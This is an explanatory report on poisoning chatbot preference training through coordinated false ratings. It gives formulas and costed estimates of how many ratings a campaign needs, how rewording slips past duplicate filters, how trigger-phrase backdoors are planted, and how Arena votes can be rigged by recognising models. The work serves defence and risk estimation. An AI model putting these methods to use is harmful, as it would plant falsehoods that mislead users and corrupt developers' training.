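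Under DPO, this works only when one of the two answers is true and the other false. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of getting one of each is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 50% but only 18% when $p$ is 90%. If the model always gives the false answer, raters never have a true answer to reject. Under KTO, praising an answer the model always gives also has no effect.

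At the start of training, a mixed pair pushes the log-odds with strength $\beta/2$, whatever $p$ is. Multiplying by $2p(1-p)$ and dividing by the two answers in each pair gives an average push of $(\beta/2)\,p(1-p)$ per answer, the same as under KTO. So in this simple model, neither method starts out safer.

Hilel and colleagues repeated their basic experiments with DPO, using the same model, amounts of data and shares of poisoned ratings. They found effects of 11% and 5%, and concluded that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method. But figures this small are hard to interpret without a starting point. On the invented facts, for example, the untrained model already chose the false statement 5% of the time. If 11% and 5% were final scores on that test, the first would be a gain of six percentage points and the second no gain. If they were gains, the final scores would be 16% and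 10%.

On either reading, DPO affected the model's multiple-choice results much less than KTO did. The researchers matched the two methods' settings as closely as they could, but a step size that suits KTO may be too small for DPO, so this result doesn't show that DPO is a defence. A developer who uses DPO should test it with its own settings before assuming it is safer.

### What rephrasing adds

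A campaigner might expect prompts that ask the same question in many different wordings to work better than prompts that repeat one wording. If every rated prompt has the same wording, training may tie the false answer to that wording. Varied prompts have mostly their meaning in common, so training has to tie the answer to that meaning, which another user's question would share.

In the MIT study, varying the prompts made little difference. It increased the effect by about 2.5% in open-ended tests, and in multiple choice the difference wasn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. This is possibly because language models already treat close rewordings alike, so their gradients in the formula above overlap and ratings on one wording affect the others anyway.

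The sample question variants in the paper's appendix differ by only a word or two. If the test used wordings that close, it is weak evidence about a campaign whose members each ask in their own style, language or setting. On current evidence, though, defenders have no reason to assume that a campaign with a thousand wordings changes the model much more than a campaign with one wording and the same number of ratings.

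### Whether rephrasing hides a campaign

Varied wording could still help a campaign avoid detection. Developers often remove duplicates from training data, and a filter for repeated text would easily find a thousand copies of one prompt but would be less likely to connect prompts that are worded differently. No published study appears to have tested this on chatbot ratings, but two studies from 2026 tested duplicate filters on other kinds of text.

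*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) is the closer study. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot looks up passages in a collection of documents before it answers. Lee and Kim planted six passages supporting the same false answer to a question. The passages were nearly identical in one version, and a language model had reworded them in the other. Lee and Kim compared several filters on 500 questions.

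The simplest filter measured word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It flagged pairs with an overlap of at least 60%, and caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups.

Another filter compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter caught many groups of reworded passages, but it also flagged honest passages about the same topic.

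| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Copied groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Even the middle row's error rate of 1.8% produces many false flags when software compares every rating with every other. The 200 honest ratings about the kettle in the earlier example form 19,900 pairs, and the filter would flag about 358 of them. If those errors fell at random, about 97% of the honest ratings would appear in at least one flagged pair. A filter that deleted every rating in a flagged pair would therefore remove nearly all the honest ratings. It would be safer to look for large groups of similar prompts and then have staff check them.

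Chat prompts are also much shorter than the passages in this experiment, which had about 100 words each. Honest users often type exactly the same short question, so a strict filter could remove many genuine ratings. The answers may be more useful than the prompts for detecting a campaign, because a campaign that rewords its prompts still has to rate the same false claim highly each time.

Rewording also made the planted passages more persuasive. When Lee and Kim gave them to the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 alongside passages supporting the true answer, the model gave the chosen false answer 4.0% of the time with copies and 22.8% with reworded passages. The reworded passages may have looked like independent sources. Qwen2.5 read the passages but wasn't trained on them, so this result doesn't contradict the small benefit of rephrasing in the MIT study.

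In *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), a paper from a different field, researchers planted marked texts in training data so they could later tell whether a model had learned from them. A filter for exact duplicates left 96% of the marked texts in place, and MinHash, a fast method for finding texts with many shared phrases, left 73%.

The researchers also paraphrased all of the marked texts, after which only 31% survived. Yet their test for whether a model had trained on the texts remained nearly as accurate, with its AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) falling only from 0.902 to 0.864. They attribute this to the links the texts made between topics, which a model can learn without the original phrases. This supports the idea that training effects can survive rewording, but detecting that a model learned from a text is much easier than making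 it repeat a falsehood to strangers.

### Later research on poisoned preferences

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the MIT experiment. The poster's lower figure for open-ended answers about invented facts comes from the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication. The first version of their study covered two factual prompts, four news stories and one security flaw on a single model. The later version added another invented animal, open-ended tests and DPO, but did not establish how much larger commercial models would change.

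Other researchers have continued to study poisoned preferences, but usually with a different kind of attacker. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker reverses some of the choices in a fixed collection of comparisons and can't add new ones. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for preference training, and "offline" means that the collection doesn't grow during training. Chatbot users can add new ratings but can't change anyone else's, so this attack would suit a dishonest employee or data supplier better than a group of users.

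*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds dishonest data to a fixed collection may need a large amount of it to mislead training. The paper also says that an attacker who can pick which existing choices to reverse may need only a small subset. This gives some reason to think that outsiders who can only submit ratings face a harder task than insiders who can edit the data. The proof is consistent with the MIT results, because dishonest ratings made up between a tenth and a half of the training data in the experiments described here.

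## Estimating how many false ratings are needed

In most of the MIT experiments, poisoned ratings made up at least a tenth of the training data. A campaign could hardly supply that share of all the ratings a large chatbot receives, but it may not need to, because honest ratings of poems and recipes do little to protect an answer about the Arden kettle. A more useful estimate starts with the number of honest ratings on the target question, which may be very small.

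### Counting the ratings on one question

Suppose the training data include 400 honest comparisons between a true and a false answer about the kettle. Raters chose the true answer 320 times and mistakenly chose the false one 80 times. A campaign would need to add 240 choices of the false answer to bring both totals to 320. If there were only 20 honest comparisons, split 16 to 4, it would need to add only 12 to make the totals equal.

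The general formula is

$$F = H\,\frac{s + q - 1}{1 - s}$$

where $F$ is the number of false comparisons the campaign needs, $H$ is the number of honest ones, $q$ is the share of honest raters who chose the true answer, and $s$ is the share of all comparisons that the campaign wants the false answer to win. For an even split, $s$ is 0.5 and the formula becomes $F = (2q-1)H$. Questions on which honest raters disagree are easier to attack. If only 60% of the 400 raters had chosen the true answer, 80 false comparisons would be enough.

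An even split cancels the honest ratings. The Bradley-Terry rule then gives the two answers equal scores, so training on these comparisons leaves the model's original preference roughly unchanged. The campaign needs 400 false ratings for the false answer to win 60% of the comparisons. In the earlier DPO example, a 60% majority raised the probability of the false answer from 20% to 94% if training ran to completion. Teaching the model the falsehood might therefore take only 160 more false ratings than cancelling the honest ones.

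In a set of a million ratings, 240 is 0.024%, or about one in 4,200. If staff read 1,000 ratings chosen at random, there is a 79% chance that they would see none from the campaign.

### What makes a question easier to attack

The danger is greatest when a topic has few honest ratings, the false ratings agree with each other, few people review the data, ratings carry a lot of weight, and the developer retrains often. The table shows how each condition affects the kettle example.

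| Situation | False comparisons needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| 400 honest comparisons, split 320 to 80 | 240 |
| Only 20 honest comparisons, split 16 to 4 | 12 |
| One in ten campaigners picks the true answer by mistake | 300 |
| Reviewers remove half of the false comparisons | 480 |
| The developer retrains every month on new ratings only | 20 in one month |
| Another signal favours the true answer, and ratings have half the weight | 274 |
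| Another signal favours the true answer, and ratings have 5% of the weight | 2,060 |

The row on monthly retraining is based on the assumption that the 400 honest comparisons arrive evenly over a year, or about 33 a month. A campaign that submits all its false ratings in one month only has to outweigh those 33. The next month's honest ratings would start to reverse the change, so the organisers would have to keep submitting false ratings to make it last.

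In the last two rows, the reward is a weighted average of the ratings score and another signal that scores the true answer 0.1 points higher than the false one. If the ratings score has half the weight, a tie requires it to be 0.1 points higher for the false answer, which means the false answer must win about 1.1 comparisons for each one the true answer wins. If the ratings score has 5% of the weight, the difference must be 1.9 points, or 6.7 wins to 1. But if the other signal scores both answers the same, 240 false comparisons produce a tie at either weight.

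### Adding sampling

Suppose an attack needs 100 poisoned examples in the training data, and the developer trains on a random 1% of all ratings. The organisers would have to submit about 10,000 false ratings. They couldn't count on luck to get by with far fewer, because 10,000 submissions would put between 80 and 120 examples into training about 95% of the time.

This calculation only works if the model responds to the *number* of poisoned examples. If it responds to their *share* of the ratings on the topic, sampling doesn't make the attack harder, because it removes honest ratings in the same proportion. In the kettle example, 240 submissions would leave an average of 2.4 false comparisons against 4 honest ones, so few that chance might decide which answer wins. The defender's estimate could therefore be 240 submissions or 10,000, depending on which assumption is right.

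The interface adds some work either way. When users regenerate an answer and compare the two versions, at most half of the attempts produce one true answer and one false one, so 240 usable comparisons take at least 480 attempts.

### What the count leaves out

The count leaves out the effect of training on other questions. The model uses shared parameters to answer related questions, so this training can help or hinder the campaign. Suppose honest users have made 5,000 comparisons about other kettles, most of which do switch off when they boil dry, and 4,000 of those comparisons correctly favour "yes". If each has a tenth of the effect of a comparison about the Arden kettle, together they push its answer towards "yes" as strongly as 300 false ratings would. That is more than the 240 needed for a tie, even though all these ratings are honest. But if raters often reward answers that follow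 the manufacturer's instructions, those ratings might protect the kettle answer even though none of them are about the kettle.

The campaign's own ratings also lose some of their effect because campaigners usually rate answers to a specially written prompt, not to the plain question. The count doesn't account for what the model had already learned from its original training text. A well-known fact that appears thousands of times in that text is probably harder to override than a detail about an obscure product.

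*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why simple counting can mislead. It considers an attacker who can see a whole set of comparisons and reverse any of the choices. The reward model describes each answer with a list of numbers, called features, and scores the answer by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results. The choices affect those weights only through one total per feature. Two different sets of choices with the same totals produce the same reward model, so the attacker can pick whichever set takes fewer reversals.

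Their method can shrink any existing attack of this kind without weakening it, and the reduction is largest when there are few features and many comparisons. The theory is idealised, since it lets the attacker reverse a fraction of a choice. Ordinary users couldn't carry out such an attack, but an insider could use this method to change the kettle answer partly through ratings on other topics. A defender who inspects only the ratings about kettles could therefore miss some of the tampering.

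### Whether the number or the share matters

Hillel and colleagues tested dilution by training a model on 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. On multiple-choice questions, the model then chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. With 200 poisoned ratings in a set of 2,000, it did so about 81% of the time. Halving the number of poisoned ratings and cutting their share from 10% to about 1% therefore lowered the rate by only about eight percentage points.

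The researchers suggest that this happens because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings mostly push it in unrelated directions and don't cancel that effect. This is plausible because the training software processes the data in small batches and updates the model after each one. If it uses every rating once and keeps the batch size fixed, adding ordinary ratings means more updates, but it doesn't shrink the updates from batches that contain poisoned ratings. A developer who uses larger batches for larger datasets would dilute each rating more, because each update follows the average of its batch.

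However, the ordinary ratings in this experiment came from a general collection, and probably almost none of them concerned the false news stories. The result shows that unrelated honest ratings give little protection, but it doesn't show what would happen if hundreds of honest users had rated answers about the same stories, as in the kettle count. The two findings are compatible because the number of honest ratings on the topic can matter a lot even if the total size of the dataset hardly matters.

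The 73% also comes from multiple-choice questions, so users would probably see the false news much less often. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about invented animals, up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000 had no visible effect.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining

The best-known evidence that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data comes from pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor.

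The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried.

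The learning rate mattered much more. In the language-switching experiment, reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A developer could use a lower learning rate when training on ratings, although the model would then learn less from honest users too.

Souly and colleagues didn't test preference training, so their result with 250 poisoned documents doesn't establish that 250 false ratings can change a chatbot. Their attacker writes the entire poisoned document, which shows the model exactly what to produce, word by word. A rating only makes one of the model's own answers somewhat more or less likely.

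The trigger phrase also gave their attacker an advantage. Honest text almost never contains it, so adding clean data doesn't teach the model to respond differently to it. A ratings campaign, by contrast, tries to change the answer to an ordinary question, which honest users may also be asking and rating. But if almost nobody else asks about the Arden kettle, its name could work much like a trigger phrase, because few honest ratings would contradict the false ones.

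Backdoors also faded when the researchers continued to train on clean data. In one experiment, they put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, and the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean ones. A campaign that finishes long before the end of training may therefore achieve less than we would expect from its number of false ratings.

The pretraining result is a good reason not to assume that a small share of false ratings in a large dataset is harmless, and the MIT dilution test supports the same conclusion. Neither gives a number that a defender can apply directly to a commercial chatbot.

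### Earlier experiments on poisoned preferences

In 2023 and 2024, several teams measured how much poisoned preference data it takes to change a model. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small or are several generations old. In most of them, the attacker also had more access than a chatbot user has.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator, someone the developer pays to rate answers. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attacker who adds complete comparisons, including the answers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises two projects, RankPoison and PoisonBench. *SAFER* (2025) summarises an experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues.

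| Study | Attacker's access | Share poisoned | Aim or result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Writes prompts and labels the model's answers | 0.5% for the reward model, about 5% for the chatbot | Harmful answers after a trigger word | LLaMA-2, 7 and 13 billion parameters |
| RankPoison | Reverses labels as an annotator | Selected labels | Noticeably longer answers | Models trained through a reward model |
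| *Best-of-Venom* | Adds comparisons with answers written by another model | About 1% | Aim: favour answers that mention a chosen name in a chosen tone | FLAN-T5 XL as the reward model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Inserts poisoned comparisons | 0.5% | Harmful backdoor | Models trained with DPO |
| PoisonBench | Controls both prompts and answers | Various small shares | Small increases in the share could have large effects | A wide range of models |

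Rando and Tramèr's attacker is the most like a chatbot user, because the attacker rates answers that the model writes. But that model hasn't had safety training yet, so it gives harmful answers much more often than a finished chatbot would. The other four attackers can edit existing labels or add comparisons of their own choosing, which a rating button doesn't allow.

Chen and colleagues (2024) also studied an attacker who acts more like an ordinary user, by submitting prompts. A defender who counts only ratings could miss such an attack.

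Rando and Tramèr's results also show why a defender should measure the finished chatbot. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmless answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data to make the chatbot itself misbehave reliably. Smaller amounts were enough when training made more passes through the data or when the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. A rating campaign would normally target a single topic too, so it may need less than 5%.

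An attacker's level of access can matter more than the number of false examples. When the MIT researchers paired false answers directly with the plain question, 200 such examples in a set of 2,000 made the model give the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. An attacker who could only rate answers achieved only 16% for invented facts, even with 5,000 examples. A defender who reads that an attack needs only 0.5% of the data should therefore first check what the attacker could do.

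### Newer experiments and theory

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. The Pythia model then showed this hostility in 30% of test answers and the Qwen model in 7%, although both had learned to prefer the hostile answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs.

The researchers suggest this is because DPO controls only the gap between the two answers. The counting example has a similar weakness, because it predicts which of two answers the ratings favour, but the model may still give a third when a user asks the question. The attacker in this experiment supplied the answers as well as the ratings, so users who could only rate answers would probably have done no better.

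In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated a number of added comparisons that is always enough for an attacker to make a model behave in a chosen way. This number grows in proportion to the existing data, both for DPO and for training through a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes it as the number attackers need, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. A cleverer attack might use fewer comparisons, so the result doesn't show that large datasets are safe.

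Nika and colleagues also give a minimum number of false ratings for DPO, but their formula subtracts the number of existing comparisons. For a large dataset the result is zero or less, so the formula can't rule out a small attack on a company that has millions of ratings.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* contains a more useful minimum, for an attacker who reverses existing choices. It applies to a simplified model that scores answers by adding up fixed features. In such a model, each reversed choice shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount of at most $2\beta$, whatever the current parameters are. The attacker therefore needs at least

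$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversals, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest data at the behaviour the attacker wants, and $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$ is its length. This length measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from that behaviour.

For a single question, ten times as many honest ratings in the same proportions make this pull ten times as strong, while ratings on unrelated questions add little to it. In this simplified setting, that is a reason to count the honest ratings on the topic rather than the total. In the kettle example, an insider could produce a tie at 200 each by reversing 120 of the 320 true choices, while outsiders would have to add 240 false ones to tie.

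A defender can use the same property before training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* explains that the defender can calculate the possible effect of reversing each choice, even without knowing what the attacker plans. Staff could then check the most influential comparisons first.

### Making an estimate for a real chatbot

A team can begin with questions whose answers someone has a reason to manipulate, such as whether a product is safe or what a local candidate has said. It should group ratings by the meaning of the question, because honest users word the same question differently. For each group, it can then count how many honest comparisons reach training and how many of those favour the true answer. If a campaign may already be under way, the team should use ratings from an earlier period.

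The formula then gives a first estimate, which is 12 false ratings for a question with only 20 honest comparisons. This mainly shows that honest ratings offer almost no protection on that question. The effect of only 12 ratings on the model could still be too small for any user to notice.

To find out how many false ratings are needed, the team has to train test copies of its model. It could add 0, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 simulated false ratings, all on answers the model itself wrote, to separate copies of the usual training data. Everything else should match the real system, including the filters, batch size, learning rate and weight of other signals. The team would then ask each trained model the target question many times, in open-ended form, and record how often the false answer appears. Repeating each run with the data in a different random order would show how much of the difference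 between models is due to chance.

To find out whether the number or the share of false ratings matters for this chatbot, the team can do two more sets of runs, one with extra honest ratings on unrelated topics and one with extra honest ratings on the target question. If only the extra ratings on the target question protect the true answer, the team should stop relying on the overall size of its dataset and collect more trustworthy ratings on the questions that have few.

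The test estimates how many false ratings must enter training. Dividing that number by the share of ratings the developer samples, and by the share of false ratings that get past review, gives the number a campaign must submit. If 300 are enough, the developer samples 1% of ratings and review stops half of the false ones, the campaign must submit about 60,000. But if the runs show that the effect depends on the share of ratings on the topic that are false, the team should not divide by the share sampled.

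## Limiting what accounts and bots can submit

A chatbot company can make false ratings harder to submit by requiring a login, checking a phone number or payment card, limiting how many ratings it accepts from one account or internet address, setting puzzles that are hard for bots, and giving repeated prompts less weight. These controls help most when an attacker needs tens of thousands of ratings, but a campaign about the Arden kettle might need only a few hundred.

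### What each control costs and how it fails

If users have to log in, every false rating must come from an account, and the company can count ratings per account. Requiring an email address adds almost nothing to the price of an account, while requiring a phone number or payment card adds more. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) describes authentication as the most effective way to raise that price. Most honest users already have a phone number or a social media profile, so the check is little trouble for them.

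Requiring a phone number or card can still put some honest users off. Someone who has asked about an illness or a politician may not want a phone number attached to the rating, and someone without a card can't rate if the company demands one. The check fails when an attacker buys ready-made accounts or recruits people who already have their own. A company can spare most honest users by saving the stricter checks for accounts that behave unusually, but a careful attacker may then never face those checks.

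A rate limit caps how many ratings one account can submit in a given period, so a large campaign needs more accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on how honest users behave, for example on their median number of ratings. The median seems too strict, since it could restrict nearly half of honest users. A cap that only the busiest 1% would reach is easier to justify. In the voting data that Huang and colleagues used, 477,322 people cast about 1.67 million votes, or 3.5 each on average, so even a low cap would probably not affect most people.

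Limiting how many ratings each internet address can submit restricts an operator who runs many accounts from one connection. It also restricts honest people who share an address, such as students at a university or customers of a mobile network. An operator with access to many addresses can stay under the limit at each one.

A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Commercial services solve them for a fee per puzzle, so a CAPTCHA adds a small cost to every action. People who take part in a campaign by hand can solve the puzzles themselves. CAPTCHAs also take up honest users' time, and some are hard for people with poor eyesight. Rating an answer normally takes one click and earns the user nothing, so many people would probably skip it if they had to solve a puzzle first.

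Losing those honest ratings helps the attacker. In the kettle example, a campaign needed 240 false comparisons to produce a tie when there were 400 honest ones. If a CAPTCHA drove away half of the honest raters, 120 would be enough. The CAPTCHA would then have to double the price of each false rating just to keep the campaign's total cost the same.

The last control is to reject repeated prompts or give them less weight, so that an attacker has to write a new prompt for every rating. In the calculations below, this makes a large difference on some systems and very little on others. Like other duplicate filters, this control can discard genuine ratings on common questions and miss reworded prompts.

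None of these controls stops 240 real people who each log in with their own account and rate one answer dishonestly. The Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI data had almost 200 times that many followers.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Much of the research on these controls concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

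The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into one score for each chatbot, based on all its contests. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older statement of the rules, gives the site's launch date as May 2023 and lists Sybil attacks among the site's security concerns.

Hiding the models' names should stop people from voting for a favourite company. Huang and colleagues tested 22 models to see whether an attacker could work out the names anyway. Asking a model to identify itself often worked, but the site already discarded votes when an answer contained a model's name. They therefore collected 50 answers from each model to each test prompt and trained a simple program to recognise one model's answers by the words in them.

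The program had to classify whether a new answer came from a particular model, and guessing would be right half the time. With the most revealing prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Even a program that used only the length of the answer was right about 70% of the time.

Image leaderboards have the same weakness. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, took 280 prompts from a public leaderboard and had 22 image generators make 30 pictures for each. They then matched unlabelled pictures to the generator whose pictures they most resembled, and were right 91% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Their attacker didn't choose the prompts, so a site can't restore anonymity just by choosing them.

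### How many votes it takes to move a model

An attacker who recognises a model can vote for it whenever it appears. Huang and colleagues simulated this on an offline copy of the leaderboard. They assumed that the attacker identified the model correctly 95% of the time and didn't vote when it seemed to be absent. They counted both votes and "interactions", which are prompts sent to the site whether or not a vote follows.

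| Move in the ranking | Votes the model already had | False votes needed | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving the target model from second to first place took about 65 interactions per vote, because the site picks models roughly at random and the target seldom appeared. Min and colleagues report in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that any given model appears in only about 1% of contests on a leaderboard with more than 190 models.

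The site can change this ratio unintentionally. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says it may show new or leading models more often. If the target appeared in one in 20 contests, an attacker could cast 696 votes in about 14,000 interactions. New models may also have few honest votes to offset the attacker's, since the policy allows a model onto the leaderboard once its rating is stable and it has at least 1,000 votes.

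This attack changes a chatbot's ranking without changing its parameters or its answers. The study is still useful to someone protecting a chatbot, because Huang and colleagues worked out how each control adds to an attacker's costs.

### The price of rigging the leaderboard

Their formula adds up three costs:

$$\text{total cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

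- $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, and $m$ is the most that one account can take during the attack. The brackets mean that the number of accounts is rounded up.
- $c_{\text{account}}$ is the price of one account.
- $c_{\text{action}}$ is the price of one action, such as the fee for solving a CAPTCHA.
- $c_{\text{detector}}$ is the one-off cost of the program that recognises the target model.

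Huang and colleagues put the last cost at no more than $440, which covers collecting answers from about 30 models to 200 prompts, at up to $2.20 per prompt. If a site had no controls, one account could carry out the whole attack for little more than that.

Suppose that an account costs $2 and an action costs one cent. These two prices are invented, and real ones will vary with the site and the checks it uses. With 45,000 interactions and a limit of 100 per account, the attacker needs 450 accounts:

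$$450 \times \$2 + 45{,}000 \times \$0.01 + \$440 = \$1{,}790$$

With a limit of 10 per account, the attacker needs 4,500 accounts and the total rises to $9,890.

A rule against repeated prompts raises the attacker's cost much more. The recognition program works only for prompts it was trained on, so the attacker has to collect a set of answers for each new prompt. Doing this for 45,000 prompts at $2.20 each costs $99,000, which includes the original $440. The total is then $100,350 with 100 actions per account and $108,450 with 10.

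The rule may not work against a company that wants to promote its own model. The company can record its model's answers and check whether one of them has appeared on the leaderboard, so it doesn't need a recognition program. At 10 actions per account, it would pay $9,450 with or without the rule. An AI company could easily afford any of these sums, so the cost mainly deters people with less money or less to gain.

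### The same controls against a rating campaign

The kettle campaign needs at least 480 attempts to get the 240 false comparisons that produce a tie. The campaigners don't need a recognition program because they can read the answers and see which one is false. The table uses the same invented prices.

| Control | Leaderboard attack, 45,000 interactions | Kettle campaign, 480 attempts |
|---|---|---|
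| 100 actions per account | $1,790 | $15 |
| 10 actions per account | $9,890 | $101 |
| 10 actions per account, and $2.20 for each new prompt | $108,450 | $1,157 |

$1,157 is much too high for a real campaign. The $2.20 pays for training a program to recognise models, which the kettle campaign doesn't need. It needs only a new wording of the question, which a language model can write for less than a cent. The rule that made leaderboard rigging about 11 times as expensive would therefore add less than $5 to the campaign's $101 bill.

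If each account takes 10 actions, the leaderboard attack needs 4,500 accounts and the kettle campaign needs 48. One person might manage 48 accounts by hand, so a company that copied its limits from the leaderboard study could stop most leaderboard attackers but hardly slow the kettle campaign.

The cap has to cover the whole period between training runs to have the effect shown in the table. A cap of 10 actions per day would allow each account 300 actions over a 30-day collection period, so two accounts could make all 480 attempts for about $9.

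A cap per question would suit this threat better. An honest user has little reason to rate answers about the same kettle repeatedly, so the company could count only one rating per account on each target question. The campaign would then need 240 accounts, costing about $485 in total. If only paying subscribers could submit ratings that count, and a subscription cost $20, the total would be about $4,805. But the ratings would then come only from subscribers, whose opinions may differ from those of other users.

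To apply such a cap, the company has to recognise when differently worded prompts ask the same thing. It can group prompts fairly loosely, because an honest user whose prompts are wrongly grouped loses only one of several ratings on similar questions.

### How sampling changes the bill

These estimates assume that every accepted rating enters training. Suppose the developer instead trains on a random 1% of them, and the campaign needs 240 false comparisons in the training data regardless of the number of honest ones. The campaign then has to submit about 24,000 comparisons, which takes 48,000 attempts. At the same prices, this costs $1,440 with 100 actions per account and $10,080 with 10, almost the same as rigging the leaderboard. Account limits become useful again because, at 10 actions per account, the campaign now needs 4,800 accounts instead of 48.

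If the *share* of false ratings on the topic determines the effect, sampling changes nothing, and 480 attempts costing $101 may still be enough. A company should plan for the cheaper attack until it has tested its own training process.

Keeping the sampling rate secret gives some extra protection, because the organisers don't know how many ratings to submit. It would also help to delay or hide any sign that the company has rejected a rating. The organisers would then have to pay for the whole campaign and wait for the next model before they could learn that ratings had failed and adjust.

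### Detecting accounts run by language models

Older bots were often easy to detect because they posted the same text repeatedly. A language model can write different prompts for each account and hold an ordinary conversation before rating anything. Most evidence on whether software can detect such accounts comes from social media.

In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites. Programs designed to recognise AI-written text couldn't tell these accounts from human ones, according to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, but the way the accounts acted together still set them apart.

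Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, wrote in Salon in 2026 that Botometer, a bot detector from his group, had also failed on these accounts. His team found them only because the operators carelessly left in messages where ChatGPT refused a request and described itself as an AI. More careful operators would filter those messages out. Menczer expects newer language models to make detection harder, but he gives no detection rate for recent accounts.

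He recommends looking for coordination, since accounts that write differently may still share patterns in timing and in the story they promote. A rating campaign would leave some of these patterns, because its accounts have to favour the same false claim before the same training run. But it would leave fewer than the Twitter accounts did, because those accounts replied to each other and shared each other's posts, while accounts that rate chatbot answers don't need to contact each other.

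Text detectors would probably do even worse on chatbot prompts than on social media posts, because a prompt may be only a few words long and honest users often paste in AI-written text. Checks on voting behaviour can also miss attackers. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that a statistical test could catch attackers who voted randomly when their target was absent but missed those who followed the public ranking.

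Even a good detector produces many false alarms when campaign accounts are rare. If a million honest users and the 48 kettle accounts all submit ratings, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of honest users would flag about 43 bots and 10,000 honest users. Blocking every flagged account would therefore mostly block honest users.

The same detector is much more useful on a single topic. If the 400 honest comparisons about the kettle came from 400 people, it would flag about 43 bots and four people, few enough accounts that staff could check them in an afternoon. The five bots it missed would have submitted about 25 false comparisons in total, too few to outweigh the honest ones. A company should run its detector on groups of ratings about the same question, starting with the questions someone has a reason to manipulate. This won't help against a campaign of real people,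 because their accounts look human.

### What Arena does now

Huang and colleagues reported the problem to the site's operators in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection from Cloudflare, rate limits and a way of detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the CAPTCHA. The operators said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the live leaderboard, but their checks could have missed some.

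Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. |
| January 2026 | It applied its filters for revealed model names and poor data more consistently, and began removing duplicate votes on images and videos. |
| March 2026 | It limited votes on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. |
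| May 2026 | It began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into anonymous contests. |

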